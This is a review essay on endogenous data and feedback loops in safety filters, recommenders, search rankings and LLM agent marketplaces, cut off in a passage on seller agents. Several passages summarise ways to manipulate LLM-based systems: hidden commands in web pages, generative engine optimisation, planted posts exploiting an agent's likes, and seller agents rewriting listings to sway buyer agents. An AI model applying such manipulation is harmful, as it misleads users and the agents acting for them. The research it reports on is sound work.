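# Endogenous data in agent ecosystems: how LLM agents and algorithmic marketplaces change what safety systems face

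## What endogenous data are and what safety systems assume

Data are endogenous when their distribution depends on the decisions of the system trained or tested on them. A distribution is how often each kind of case occurs, such as the share of a marketplace's new listings that are scams, or the share of those scams that ask for payment by bank wire. Fraud detectors, moderation filters, intrusion detectors and guardrails (separate classifiers that screen the inputs and outputs of a large language model, or LLM) all work on endogenous data. These are safety systems, components that detect, block or limit harm, and they act on people and programs that can respond.

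Engineers usually build a safety system by labeling past cases, training on most of them and testing on the rest. They use the test score to forecast how well the system will work in use. Suppose a marketplace receives 10,000 new listings a week, 200 of them scams, and a filter blocks any listing that contains a phrase from a fixed list. That rule is the filter's policy, and once it runs on live listings it is the deployed policy. In the listings from before release, 160 of the 200 scams contain a listed phrase, and so do 40 honest listings. The filter therefore catches 80% of the scams, and 80% of the listings it blocks are scams.

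A month after release, the scammers have noticed which listings disappear. They still post 200 scams a week, but only 30 contain a listed phrase, while the 40 honest sellers who use those phrases haven't changed their wording. The filter now catches 15% of scams, and more than half of the listings it blocks are honest. It still scores 80% on the old test set. If engineers add phrases from the new listings, the scammers reword again. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions change the data that shape its later decisions.

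A holiday rush of toy listings would also change the distribution, but that shift would be exogenous because it would have happened without the filter. Fybish and Susnjak (2026) illustrate the difference with hospital examples in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works. A population ages whether or not anyone deploys a model, whereas a triage model can change who arrives and when. An endogenous shift may change only the mix of inputs (covariate shift), or it may change the relation between inputs and outcomes (concept shift). Both affect the phrase filter, since fewer listings contain a listed phrase and most of those that do are now honest.

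Most real platforms have both kinds of shift at once. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data at time t as a mixture:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

Here θ is the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution that deploying the model produces (the distribution map), and P_t is a distribution that the model does not influence. The weight on P_t, α_t, lies between 0 and 1. If a quarter of the marketplace's listings come from importers who paste in catalogue text and never adjust it, α_t is 0.25. P_t may stay constant over time, so a large α_t does not by itself mean a large exogenous shift.

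The cause of a shift matters because it determines the remedy. A holiday rush does not depend on the filter, so retraining the filter on fresh listings repairs it. When scammers have reworded their listings to get past the filter, retraining gives them a reason to reword again. Telling the causes apart is hard. Outside events happen before the system measures anything, as *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) points out, so their effects run through the whole data pipeline and can resemble a fault inside it. A fall in the number of blocked listings is also ambiguous, because the scammers may have reworded their listings or may have given up and left. Both are endogenous shifts, but the operator wanted only the second.

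### Three assumptions in standard AI development

The old test score misleads only if someone reads it as a description of the future. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, trace that reading to three assumptions that AI developers rarely state. The first, exogeneity, is that the process generating the data does not depend on the policy. The second, stationarity, is that the distribution in deployment matches the one in training and testing. The third, which they call singleton framing, is that a single system acts on the world and other agents are just patterns in it to predict and exploit. Developers pretrain LLMs on fixed collections of text, tune them against frozen reward models and compare them on benchmarks that stay the same when the system improves. The filter's test set is a small example of the same setup.

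Theirs is a position paper. It argues for a different research programme and reports no experiments of its own, and its main concern is far more capable systems than a phrase filter. Its definitions carry over all the same. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, in which a system in state s takes action a, collects a reward R(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Both P and R are fixed in advance. A problem exhibits endogenous non-stationarity when deploying a policy π changes either of them because other agents adapt to it:

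P_π(s′ | s, a) ≠ P(s′ | s, a) or R_π(s, a) ≠ R(s, a)

Before release, a seller whose wire-payment listing was blocked might have given up. Once sellers have learned the list, a blocked seller posts a reworded listing the same evening.

The train-test-deploy gap is the loss of performance that follows:

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

J is the expected sum of discounted rewards. J_train uses the historical dynamics P, and J_deploy uses the dynamics P_π that the policy itself brought about. If the invented filter earns one point for each scam it catches in a week, the gap is 160 − 30 = 130 points. This difference measures the policy's effect because nothing else changed in the example. On a real platform, the observed fall would also include exogenous shift, and the definition gives no method for removing it. The definition is also narrower than the idea of endogenous data, since it counts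 only changes caused by other agents' adaptation. A filter can distort its own data even when nobody adapts, because staff check some listings and ignore others.

Trivedi and colleagues describe a self-undermining property, in which a training step that raises performance on historical data lowers it in deployment. They split the change in deployment performance into two parts, the direct effect of a better policy if other agents don't change their behavior, and the effect of those agents adapting. The total is negative if the adaptation harms the deployer and is strong enough to outweigh the direct gain. Both conditions are assumptions about the other agents. Scammers who quit when the filter improves would violate them, and a platform can find out whether the conditions hold only by observing how its scammers respond.

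The paper cites cases from earlier studies as evidence that agents adapt. When users began posting LLM-generated text and images, platforms rewrote their content rules. Users then tailored posts and prompts to evade the detectors, and platforms responded by building LLMs into the detectors. Search engines and web spammers have adapted to each other in this way for decades. These cases show that people, institutions and programs respond, but they do not measure how much performance any one system lost. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also argues that other agents' adaptations are a key source of distribution shift and that single-agent methods ignore them or treat them as exogenous. This is weak corroboration because the two works share an author, Joel Leibo.

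Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons against predicting how others will adapt to a system and training it against that prediction. Other agents will adapt to the prediction, a new system creates situations for which no record exists, and the number of parties makes the full problem intractable. These are good reasons to doubt complete prediction, but they are much less convincing against rough estimates. A fraud team can estimate how quickly its phrase list will go stale without forecasting society's response to superintelligence. Lee and Zrnic analyse methods that slightly perturb the deployed model and use the resulting change in the data to adjust it. These methods have proven bounds under stated assumptions.

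Most of the available evidence about safety systems comes from before release. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) observe that developers run pre-deployment evaluations mostly in controlled settings, which cannot account for real-world dynamics. NIST's summary of the report lists insufficient research on human-AI feedback loops as a gap and detecting drift as a barrier.

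### Five ways deployment changes data

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) sorts the feedback loops in 24 papers by which part of the pipeline a decision affects. Adapted to safety systems, this scheme suggests that deployment can change which cases get labels, how ordinary people behave, how opponents adapt, who takes part, and which outputs return as inputs or training data.

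Selective labels exist only for cases that the system's own decisions caused someone to check. A lender learns whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan, and police record crime where they patrol. If the marketplace's staff review only blocked listings, they confirm 30 scams and 40 wrongly blocked listings a week, but the 170 scams that got through are never labeled as scams. A test set built from reviewed cases therefore contains no missed scams, and the filter appears to catch every one. Mistaken rejections can persist too. Fybish and Susnjak mention fraud models that reject genuine applicants for bank accounts and so bias the data for later models. A rejected applicant never gets the account that would have shown the model was wrong.

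People who mean no harm also change their behaviour, and this usually causes false alarms. Trivedi and colleagues cite a study in which auto-complete steered writers toward the suggested phrases and made their wording more alike. A spam detector that treats near-identical wording as a sign of bots would flag these writers.

Behaviour can also change the outcome that the system predicts. In one of Fybish and Susnjak's examples, a hospital model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted, staff follow up, and the patient stays well. A model retrained on that result underestimates the risk for the next patient who gets no follow-up. The same error can occur with fraud warnings. When a buyer heeds a warning and does not pay, the case is recorded as a false alarm, and retraining on it weakens future warnings.

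Opponents adapt deliberately, looking for the places where the system is weakest. Pagan and colleagues describe a model of inspectors who cannot cover every site, in which incidents rise where nobody inspects and fall elsewhere in proportion to the inspection. Missed harm then concentrates where the operator collects the least data, and the old test score is most out of date for the cases that matter most. The 130 scams a week that the filter no longer catches are an example. If engineers respond by updating the filter to treat odd spelling as evasion, it will also block honest sellers who reword their listings after hearing that a phrase gets listings blocked.

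Some people respond by leaving. Non-native speakers may stop using a voice assistant that misunderstands them. Its developers then receive recordings mainly from native speakers, and the next model may serve non-native speakers even worse. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform of 1,000 users on which anyone who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who remained. One group shrank from 504 members to 89 after 10,000 steps. Such departures can make a safety system appear to improve. If honest sellers move to another site because a filter blocks them month after month, the count of false alarms falls and the system's score rises.

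A system's outputs can return as data. For example, a moderation team may store a filter's decisions as labels and train the next filter on them. Agreement between the two filters is then little evidence that either is right. Trivedi and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital where radiologists confirm an AI's suggestions, the AI learns from the confirmations, and senior doctors catch fewer of the errors that the AI misses.

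The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions this route. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This requirement doesn't cover a filter with frozen parameters, even if every scammer has learned to evade it. However, a more general provision in the same article calls for resilience to errors that arise from interaction with people and other systems.

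Several of these changes can happen at once, and some help. In another simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a platform kept updating its record of what users clicked on, and the loop removed an initial error in how it measured one group's interests.

### The order of work

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) propose in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* that designers mathematically model how a system and its users change each other. Designers can then use the model to specify the interaction, monitor it, and anticipate and control its effects. They found that research on recommender systems had concentrated on anticipating and controlling, but an operator who must keep a safety system reliable cannot start with those two steps.

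The operator first traces a decision from the moment a seller can notice it to the moment its consequences reach a training set, a test set or a threshold, noting who can respond along the way. The operator can then calculate whether repeated retraining will stabilize the model or keep changing it indefinitely as sellers respond. The result depends heavily on sensitivity, which is how far the data distribution moves for a given change in the model. This calculation requires measurements from the platform itself, taken before and after release.

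Updating the model comes later than most teams would like, because a model retrained on traffic that the filter has already shaped can inherit every distortion described above. The operator sets alarm thresholds after the update, since they depend on the errors of the model now in use. The remaining option is to change the platform's rules on how much a seller learns about why the filter blocked a listing, what a new account costs, and which listings go to random review. A new rule changes how sellers respond, so the operator has to trace the loop again.

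## How recommenders train on behaviour they shaped

The feedback loop is easiest to follow in a recommender system, which chooses the products, posts or songs that each user sees. Suppose a marketplace sells two lamps that buyers like equally, and each lamp gets a click from one viewer in ten. In the first week the recommender happens to show lamp A to 600 buyers and lamp B to 400, so the lamps collect 60 and 40 clicks. Engineers train the next model on these totals, and it shows lamp A to all 1,000 buyers. Lamp A gets 100 more clicks, while lamp B gets none because nobody saw it. The totals are now 160 and 40, so the third model treats lamp A as four times as popular, although buyers still like the two lamps equally.

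Clicks are selective labels, because a user can click only on what the recommender displays. Suppose lamp A gets 160 clicks from 1,600 views and lamp B gets 40 from 400. If the platform logs views, engineers can see that both lamps have the same click rate. Without that log, they can't tell a lamp that buyers disliked from one that buyers never saw. A recommender can also misjudge users when it learns from selective data. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives a toy example in which a film recommender, learning from its own earlier choices, wrongly infers that two viewers have the same taste. A recommender that picks films at random does not make this error.

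### Similar users and runaway interests

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated the cycle with 100 users and ten new items at every step. They gave each user fixed tastes, so recommendations could change what users consumed but not what they liked. Simulated users multiplied each item's appeal by n^(−0.8), where n was its place in the ranked list, so they would choose the tenth item over the first only if it appealed to them more than six times as much. The researchers compared four common methods with a random recommender and an ideal one that knew every user's true tastes.

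In one version, they trained each method once, after 50 steps, and observed users for 50 more. In the other, they trained it after ten steps and again at each of the remaining 90. To measure how alike users were, they paired each user with the one the system rated most similar, then divided the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one had consumed. After a single training round, the pairs became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations and then drifted back. Under repeated training, all four methods made users increasingly alike, with no matching gain in how much users valued what they consumed. The users who got the least value were generally those whose behaviour had converged most.

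A test with one round of training would have missed most of this effect. Yet researchers test most remedies for recommender bias in a single round, according to *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review. Chaney and her co-authors warn that data collected under one recommender favour similar recommenders in later tests. They advise platforms to log what the system recommended alongside what users did.

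Tastes themselves may also move. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues model a user's interest in item a at time t as a number μ_t(a), which changes whenever the system shows the item:

μ_{t+1}(a) = μ_t(a) + δ(a) after a click, or μ_t(a) − δ(a) if the user ignores it

When δ(a) is positive, a click raises interest, which makes the next click more likely. The researchers call interests degenerate when their distance from the starting point can grow without limit. They prove that interest in any item the system keeps showing forever becomes degenerate, as long as it has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below.

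The simulation had 100 items, and the recommender showed five at each of 5,000 steps. Four of the five recommenders tested soon narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most, while the fifth picked items at random. A recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests pushed those interests to extremes faster than two algorithms that had to learn from clicks, so greater accuracy made the drift worse. Adding a little random noise made it worse still, because the noise helped the perfect recommender find items with stronger reinforcement. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. Steadily adding new items to the pool stopped the drift for the random recommender and the two learning algorithms.

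These simulated users drift because the researchers built reinforcement into them. The experiment can rank recommender designs by how fast they cause drift, but it can't show that real tastes behave this way. Chaney's and Jiang's models could produce click logs that look the same, but they differ in what would happen if the platform varied its recommendations. Chaney's users would return to varied behaviour, whereas Jiang's would still want what the old system had taught them to want.

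*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations that started from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records. The researchers retrained eight recommenders every month for two simulated years and varied the adoption rate, the probability that a user follows a recommendation. On Amazon, demand usually became more concentrated as adoption rose. One method's Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a few items account for all sales, rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. The coefficient changed much less on Last.fm.

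They also found that each user's consumption became less diverse over time at every adoption rate they tested, including zero, at which nobody follows a recommendation. Part of the narrowing therefore probably comes from the simulated users' own habits, since their choice model draws 40% of the items a user considers from those the user has bought or played most. Evidence from live platforms is mixed. *Correcting the User Feedback-Loop Bias for Recommendation Systems* (2021) reports feedback-loop bias in real recommendation data, but the online experiments that Barlacchi and colleagues review have conflicting results on whether recommendations narrow or widen what people consume.

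### LLMs inside the recommender

In all of these models, the recommender selects from what people really made and did, but an LLM can add records of its own. In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) surveyed 116 studies of LLM-powered recommenders and tested the three roles they considered most influential. As an augmenter, the LLM invents interactions, for example by guessing which of two unsold products a user would prefer. As a representer, it writes profiles of users and items. As a recommender, it picks the items users see.

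The researchers took logs of film ratings (MovieLens), Amazon book purchases and Yelp visits, and split each at a point in time. They trained a recommender on the earlier part and divided the later part into five periods. In each period, the recommender suggested as many items as the user had really consumed. The simulation then added a share α of those recommendations to the log as if the user had consumed them, filled the remaining places with the user's real choices, and retrained the recommender. For a user with ten films in a period and α = 0.5, the log gains five recommendations and five real choices. Lee and Zrnic's α_t has the opposite meaning, since it weights the data that a model does not influence.

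The LLM's profiles contained many errors from the start. On MovieLens, they gave the wrong occupation for 93% of users and the wrong age for 74%. They labelled many users "film critics", an occupation that does not exist in the dataset. The LLM that picked items directly also recommended nonexistent films in 4% of cases and nonexistent Yelp businesses in 13%. This item-picking LLM was a small open model, OPT-6.7B, so stronger models may invent less. When the researchers replaced the profile-writing model with two others, similar problems remained.

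With α = 1, the recommendations became more skewed towards popular items over time. The profile errors persisted without growing much, and the error rate for occupation stayed above 93%. Accuracy fell slightly, with the LLM recommender's recall on MovieLens (the share of a user's real choices that it recommended) dropping by up to 6% between the first and fifth periods. With α = 0.5, real choices made up half of the new data, which would help almost any model. Recall on MovieLens then rose by 24%, and the biases were generally weaker.

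Park and colleagues conclude that the LLM comes to rely on its own earlier recommendations. The model gave the most attention to an injected item for 86–92% of users when α was 1, and for 45–65% when α was 0.5. These figures offer only limited support for the conclusion, because a model that attends mainly to recent items would produce a figure near 50% when half of those items are injected, even without any special reliance on them. A comparison with LightGCN, a conventional recommender, is more persuasive. The distance between two groups of users in the LLM system's internal representation grew from 3.7 to 9.3, while LightGCN showed much weaker separation or none under the same procedure. The researchers acknowledge that α = 1 is a stress test, since real users never do everything a recommender suggests.

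### When the users are agents

A second change is that recommendations may go to agents acting for people. In *Who Are We Recommending To?*, a position paper from Spotify, Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) argue that clicks and viewing time measure what people want only if a person receives the recommendation. They expect people to delegate most readily when they can state their preferences exactly, a machine can check the result and mistakes do little harm. By these criteria, people would delegate reordering printer paper before planning a honeymoon. Marketplaces would therefore lose records of human browsing first for routine purchases.

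In *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, Li, Han and Zhang (2026) tested ordinary recommenders on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where only AI agents post. Their dataset covers 175,021 agents and 6,232 forums over ten weeks. They kept the 79,643 agents with at least five posts or comments, trained nine methods on weeks 1 to 9, and predicted which new forums each agent would join in week 10. They measured Recall@10, the share of an agent's new forums that appeared in a method's top ten suggestions, averaged over agents.

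| Method | What it uses to rank forums | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN | Which forums the same agents use | 2.36% |
| LightGCN | The network of agents and forums | 2.36% |
| TopPopular | Total activity in each forum | 2.32% |
| SASRec | The order in which an agent used forums | 2.32% |
| BPR-MF | A learned profile of each agent | 1.53% |
| UserKNN | Agents with similar histories | 1.52% |
| HybridMF | A learned profile and the text of the agent's posts | 1.31% |
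| ContentBased | The text of the agent's posts | 0.56% |
| Random | Nothing | 0.00% |

The top four methods were statistically tied, so a plain list of popular forums did as well as any other method. Matching forums to the agents' written self-descriptions found only 0.11% of the new forums. Scarce data do not fully explain why profiles predict poorly, because even among agents with at least 100 recorded interactions, BPR-MF found 0.24% of the new forums and ItemKNN 0.84%. Predictions did not get worse as the gap between training and testing grew from one week to four, whereas human tastes usually drift enough to make an old model less accurate.

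Li and colleagues suggest that agents have weak personal preferences, perhaps because many share the same underlying LLM and keep little memory between sessions. If so, the changing tastes that Jiang describes would contribute less to the loop for agents, and what the platform displays would drive most of it. The evidence for weak preferences is suggestive at best. LightGCN also learns a representation of every agent, yet it ties for first place. The test counts only new forums, so it doesn't measure how well a model predicts that an agent will return to a favourite one, which is where a lasting preference would show most clearly. The researchers also had no record of what each agent saw, so a popular forum may attract agents because Moltbook displays it more often, as lamp A attracted clicks.

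Agents with richer memories, or agents shopping for people on an ordinary marketplace, might behave differently, but there is little data on either. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) suggests that simulation could at first be the only source of data on recommendations that agents handle for people.

Even a full log of an agent's actions would not reveal whose intentions they express. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behind the Prompt* that an operator could have privately told an agent to write any post it might have written unprompted. The text, timing and votes would be identical, so an observer cannot tell from a single post whether the agent or the operator initiated it. A very fast reaction to a news event is a partial exception, because no human would have had time to send instructions.

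They then asked whether the mix of agents affects a model trained on their behaviour. Using 12 days of Moltbook data, they scored agents on signals such as karma (the site's reputation score), a verified email address and a link to a known owner. They trained a click model, which predicts what users will choose, on upvotes, and gradually replaced agents from the top 40% with agents from the bottom 40%. They measured the model's accuracy by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen upvoted item above one without an upvote. When low-scoring agents made up half of the training data, AUC fell from 0.640 to 0.586, a relative drop of 8.5%. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the model lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing.

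Both groups in the experiment are agents, so it does not compare agents with humans. It also uses upvotes as a rough substitute for clicks. Karma made up a fifth of the score that separated the groups, so some of their difference in upvotes comes from how the groups were defined. The click model's output did not change what agents saw next, so the drop measures how much the mix of users matters in a single round of training. In a live system where the output did change what agents saw, the drop could be larger or smaller.

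### Reports, engagement and profiles as safety signals

None of these studies tested a moderation filter or an abuse detector. But many such systems take user reports, engagement or account profiles as inputs, and a recommender affects all three.

Suppose one human viewer in 50 reports a scam listing, and staff review any listing with five reports. A scam that the recommender shows to 5,000 people gets about 100 reports, while one shown to 50 people gets about one, so staff don't review it. If a new ranking model shows each scam to only a small audience, few scams reach five reports and the marketplace appears safer. Buyer agents, the LLM agents that choose goods for a user, can have a similar effect. If they make up half of the viewers and never report anything, the first scam gets about 50 reports instead of 100. Dividing reports by human views would correct both errors, but only if the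 platform logs views and can tell people from agents.

Engagement also becomes ambiguous. A recommender that steers honest buyers towards the same listings can make them look like accounts that one person controls, just as auto-complete can make honest writers look like bots. Agents that share an LLM could also look like they have a single controller. High engagement doesn't prove quality either. *The Like Trap* (2026) shows that attackers can exploit an agent's likes to fill its feed with planted posts.

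Profiles help a platform notice a stolen account, because the thief behaves differently from the owner. An agent with weak habits of its own gives the platform little to compare new behaviour against, and its operator can suddenly change how it behaves with a new private instruction. If a filter for age-restricted goods relied on LLM-written profiles as inaccurate as those in EchoTrace, it would also apply the wrong rule to many users, and retraining would not necessarily correct the ages.

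Li and colleagues propose that platforms identify agents and exclude them from training and evaluation. That makes sense for a recommender that serves people, but a safety team that did the same would miss abuse committed by agents or aimed at them. It would do better to keep the agent traffic and measure errors on it separately. The team would still face the attribution problem that Zerhoudi and colleagues describe, which affects some decisions more than others. The marketplace can remove a scam listing without knowing whether the scam originated with the agent or its operator, but it may need to know before it bans the operator.

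## How sellers change rankings and agent marketplaces

In the lamp example, the recommender's estimates of the two listings changed while the listings stayed the same. On a real marketplace, the seller of lamp B would notice lamp A at the top and rewrite the listing. Researchers call this competitive search, where publishers want to rank high for certain queries and edit their documents in response to the rankings they see. The ranking then changes the text as well as the clicks, so a filter that checks listings one at a time receives text that the ranking helped shape.

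### How a ranking changes what publishers write

Most search engines follow the probability ranking principle, which orders documents by how likely each one is to be relevant to the query. Tennenholtz and Kurland (2019), in *Rethinking Search Engines and Recommendation Systems*, argue that this principle is no longer optimal once publishers respond to it. Suppose a page contains a guide to desk lamps and the only instructions on the web for repairing a certain switch. For the query "best desk lamp", the engine ranks pages that cover only desk lamps higher, so the publisher deletes the repair instructions to move up. The engine ranked the pages correctly for that query, but people who need the instructions can no longer find them. In their game-theoretic models, the principle gives publishers too little reason to cover varied topics, and some randomness in the ranking can make users better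 off overall.

Publishers rarely know the ranking rule, but they can see which page came first. In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) ran contests in which students wrote documents for given queries, saw the resulting ranking and revised their text for the next round. The students gradually made their documents more like earlier winners. A few measures of how a document had changed, especially whether it had become more like past winners, accurately predicted whether it would rise to first place, without any use of the ranking function.

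The researchers also proved that copying makes sense for a publisher who knows very little. Suppose the publisher's page uses the word "lamp" twice and ranks below a page that uses it six times. If the publisher believes that there is one ideal number of uses, and that a page does worse the further it is from that number on either side, then the ideal must be more than two. Using the word less often could only hurt, so any sensible revision moves the page towards the winner. The ranking function in the contests had no single ideal of this kind, but the students behaved roughly as if it did. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) points out that several standard ranking formulas do have a single peak, so their belief would often be right.

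None of this requires spam. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) uses the term "white-hat" for edits that do not lower a document's quality, and Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Competitive Search*, warn that publishers' competition for rank reduces the range of topics across the collection. A filter that checks pages one at a time has no basis for blocking a white-hat edit, and it can't detect the missing repair instructions because they aren't on any page it checks.

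Copying causes a more direct problem, because a scammer who copies the top honest listing removes any difference in wording that used to set scam listings apart. Raifer and colleagues note that spammers have long stitched passages from legitimate pages into their own. A filter for near-identical text will catch some of these copies, but it will also catch honest sellers who copied the same listing.

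### Pages written for generative engines

A generative engine, such as a chatbot with web search, retrieves pages and writes a single answer that cites some of them. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, introduced the term generative engine optimisation for editing content to make it more visible in such answers. Their often-quoted finding is that a rewrite can raise visibility by up to 40%. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a review of 45 studies, this figure comes from a test in which GPT-3.5 was given the top five Google results for a query and asked to write an answer. Adding quotations to one of the five pages raised that page's share of the answer, with earlier passages weighted more heavily, from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative increase of about 40%. Because GPT-3.5 was given the page, the result does not show that the edit would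 help an engine find it.

Martinez splits the probability that an engine cites a page into three factors:

P(cited) = P(engine searches) × P(page retrieved | search) × P(page cited | retrieved)

Suppose an engine searches the web for half of all questions, retrieves a given page in 10% of those searches and cites it in 40% of those cases. The page then has a 2% chance of being cited for any one question. If a rewrite of the page raises the citation rate from 40% to 56% but lowers the retrieval rate from 10% to 7%, the overall chance stays at about 2%, even though the citation rate rose by 40% in relative terms.

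Martinez describes such losses in SAGEO Arena, a test that includes the retrieval step. Rewriting the body text of pages reduced their presence in the top 20 results by about 9% and their final citations by 6%. In another test, C-SEO Bench, only three of 54 combinations of rewriting method and subject area brought a significant gain. The gains also shrank as more publishers adopted the method, which is expected when publishers compete for shares of a single answer. In the original experiment, adding references to the page in fifth place more than doubled its share, while the same edit to the page in first place lowered its share by 30%.

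Deliberate manipulation has clearer effects. In one study that Martinez cites, attackers raised the rate at which commercial systems recommended a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. Martinez proposes four tests for telling acceptable optimisation from manipulation: the facts stay true, the evidence is verifiable, the text contains no hidden commands to the model, and the publisher discloses any commercial interest. A filter with access only to the text can check for hidden commands, but the other three tests require a product record, the cited source and information about who paid for the page, respectively.

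Filters often check for suspicious words or for high perplexity, which means that a language model assigns the text a low probability. According to Martinez, most of the attacks in one benchmark triggered at least one of these checks, but some white-hat rewrites passed both in certain subject areas. The checks can therefore catch crude attacks, but they can't measure how much of a marketplace's text sellers have rewritten to influence a model.

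### AI-written pages in search results

Publishers can also use LLMs to produce many more pages. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested how this affects search results. They used Google to collect ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions from a standard search dataset. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small LLM, combine random selections of these pages into 20 new articles per question, and told it to write like a specialist in search engine optimisation. They added one article per question in each of 20 rounds, until AI-written pages made up two thirds of the pool. They ranked the pool with BM25, a common formula based on matching words, and separately with an LLM.

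| AI-written share of pool | AI-written share of top ten (BM25) | AI-written share of top ten (LLM ranker) | Answer accuracy (BM25) | Answer accuracy (LLM ranker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% | 68% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69% | 70% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 68% | 70% |

Both rankers favoured AI-written pages, putting more of them in the top ten at the end than the 67% expected from a ranker that ignored who wrote a page. Accuracy held up because the new articles were good, with an LLM judge marking 67% of them as factually correct, compared with 52% of the original pages. Anyone who monitored only the accuracy of answers would have seen no change while the sources were replaced.

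A filter that checks pages one at a time would pass nearly all of these articles, usually correctly. But there are fewer independent sources than articles, because all 20 articles on a question draw on the same ten pages. An error in one of those pages can reappear in several articles and look like agreement between separate authors. A fact-checking system that counts how many pages support a claim would give the error a higher confidence score.

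A second test used harmful pages. An LLM wrote clickbait and then replaced names and numbers with plausible false ones. Under BM25, these pages filled 24% of the top ten when they made up half of the pool, and 19% when they made up two thirds. Under the LLM ranker, they filled less than 0.1%. Even with BM25, the model that wrote the answers almost never cited a false page, yet its accuracy fell from 68% to 66%. The false pages may have lowered accuracy just by taking places that useful pages would have filled.

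Yu and colleagues describe retrieval collapse as a two-stage process in which good AI-written pages take over the results, and then low-quality or hostile pages enter them. They tested the stages separately, with different pools of articles, so the experiment does not show that the first leads to the second. The articles also arrived on a fixed schedule, regardless of how they ranked. The study therefore measures how the pool changes the results but leaves out the rest of the feedback loop, in which publishers see which pages rank well and write more like them.

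### What buyer agents respond to

When an agent does the shopping, a seller writes for the model that makes the purchase. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop with eight products in two rows of four. They asked agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose a product for a typical person, and randomly varied positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. The paper's exact figures are out of date because the models are from 2025, but the experiment shows how to separate the causes of an agent's choice.

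All three agents preferred the top row, though they favoured different columns. If the products were otherwise identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and the one in the middle of the top row about five times as often. Neither telling the agents to ignore position nor replacing the web page with a plain text list removed the effect. A "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chance of selection, while an "Overall Pick" badge raised a 10% chance to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model.

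The researchers then tested a seller's response. They recorded each buyer agent's choices over 200 trials with shuffled product positions, then picked one product at random from those that had made sales. They gave its details and the market shares of all eight products to a seller agent, an LLM that writes listings for a vendor. The seller agent rewrote that product's description and was told not to invent features. The researchers repeated the 200 trials with the same shuffled positions, so any change beyond chance came from the new description.

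The rewritten product gained an average of 2.7 percentage points of market share with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 points with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rewrite made no significant difference in three quarters of the combinations of product category and buyer model, but it added between 9 and 24 points in the other quarter. A seller who can easily try many rewrites can keep the few that work, even if most don't.

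If the seller agent obeyed the instruction not to invent features, its successful descriptions contained nothing a filter should block, yet one of them moved almost a quarter of a market's sales. The change is visible only when comparing sales figures from before and after the rewrite.

Sales can also jump for reasons unrelated to any seller. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row, and market shares moved substantially. This shift is exogenous to the marketplace. A fraud detector that treats a sudden rise in sales as suspicious could flag honest sellers on the day an AI company updates its model.

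### Toolflation

Only one seller changed its text in that experiment. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) let ten sellers respond to one another for 19 rounds. The goods were real tools from the Apify store, where vendors offer programs that collect information from websites. The researchers chose ten popular tools from a search for "amazon" and ten from a search for "instagram". For each platform, they fixed 30 targets (products or accounts) and 12 fields, such as price, rating or number of followers, and made one question from each pairing of target and field, for a total of 360.

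Before opening the market, they ran every tool on every target, so they knew which tools could answer which questions. The best Amazon tool answered 92% of the questions and the second best 83%, while four answered none. A buyer who picked Amazon tools at random would succeed on 28% of questions, and one who always picked a suitable tool would succeed on 98%. For Instagram, the figures were 35% and 94%.

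The buyers were two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. For each question, a buyer saw ten tool descriptions of up to 300 characters, reshuffled each time, and chose one tool. Each tool had a seller agent, which received the vendor's original description, the tool's input format and one real output record. It also saw every current description and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. The seller's prompt stated its objective in one sentence, to be selected more often in the next round, and did not mention honesty or exaggeration. All ten sellers in a market ran on the same model, and the researchers tested five models against both buyers on both platforms, for a total of 20 markets.

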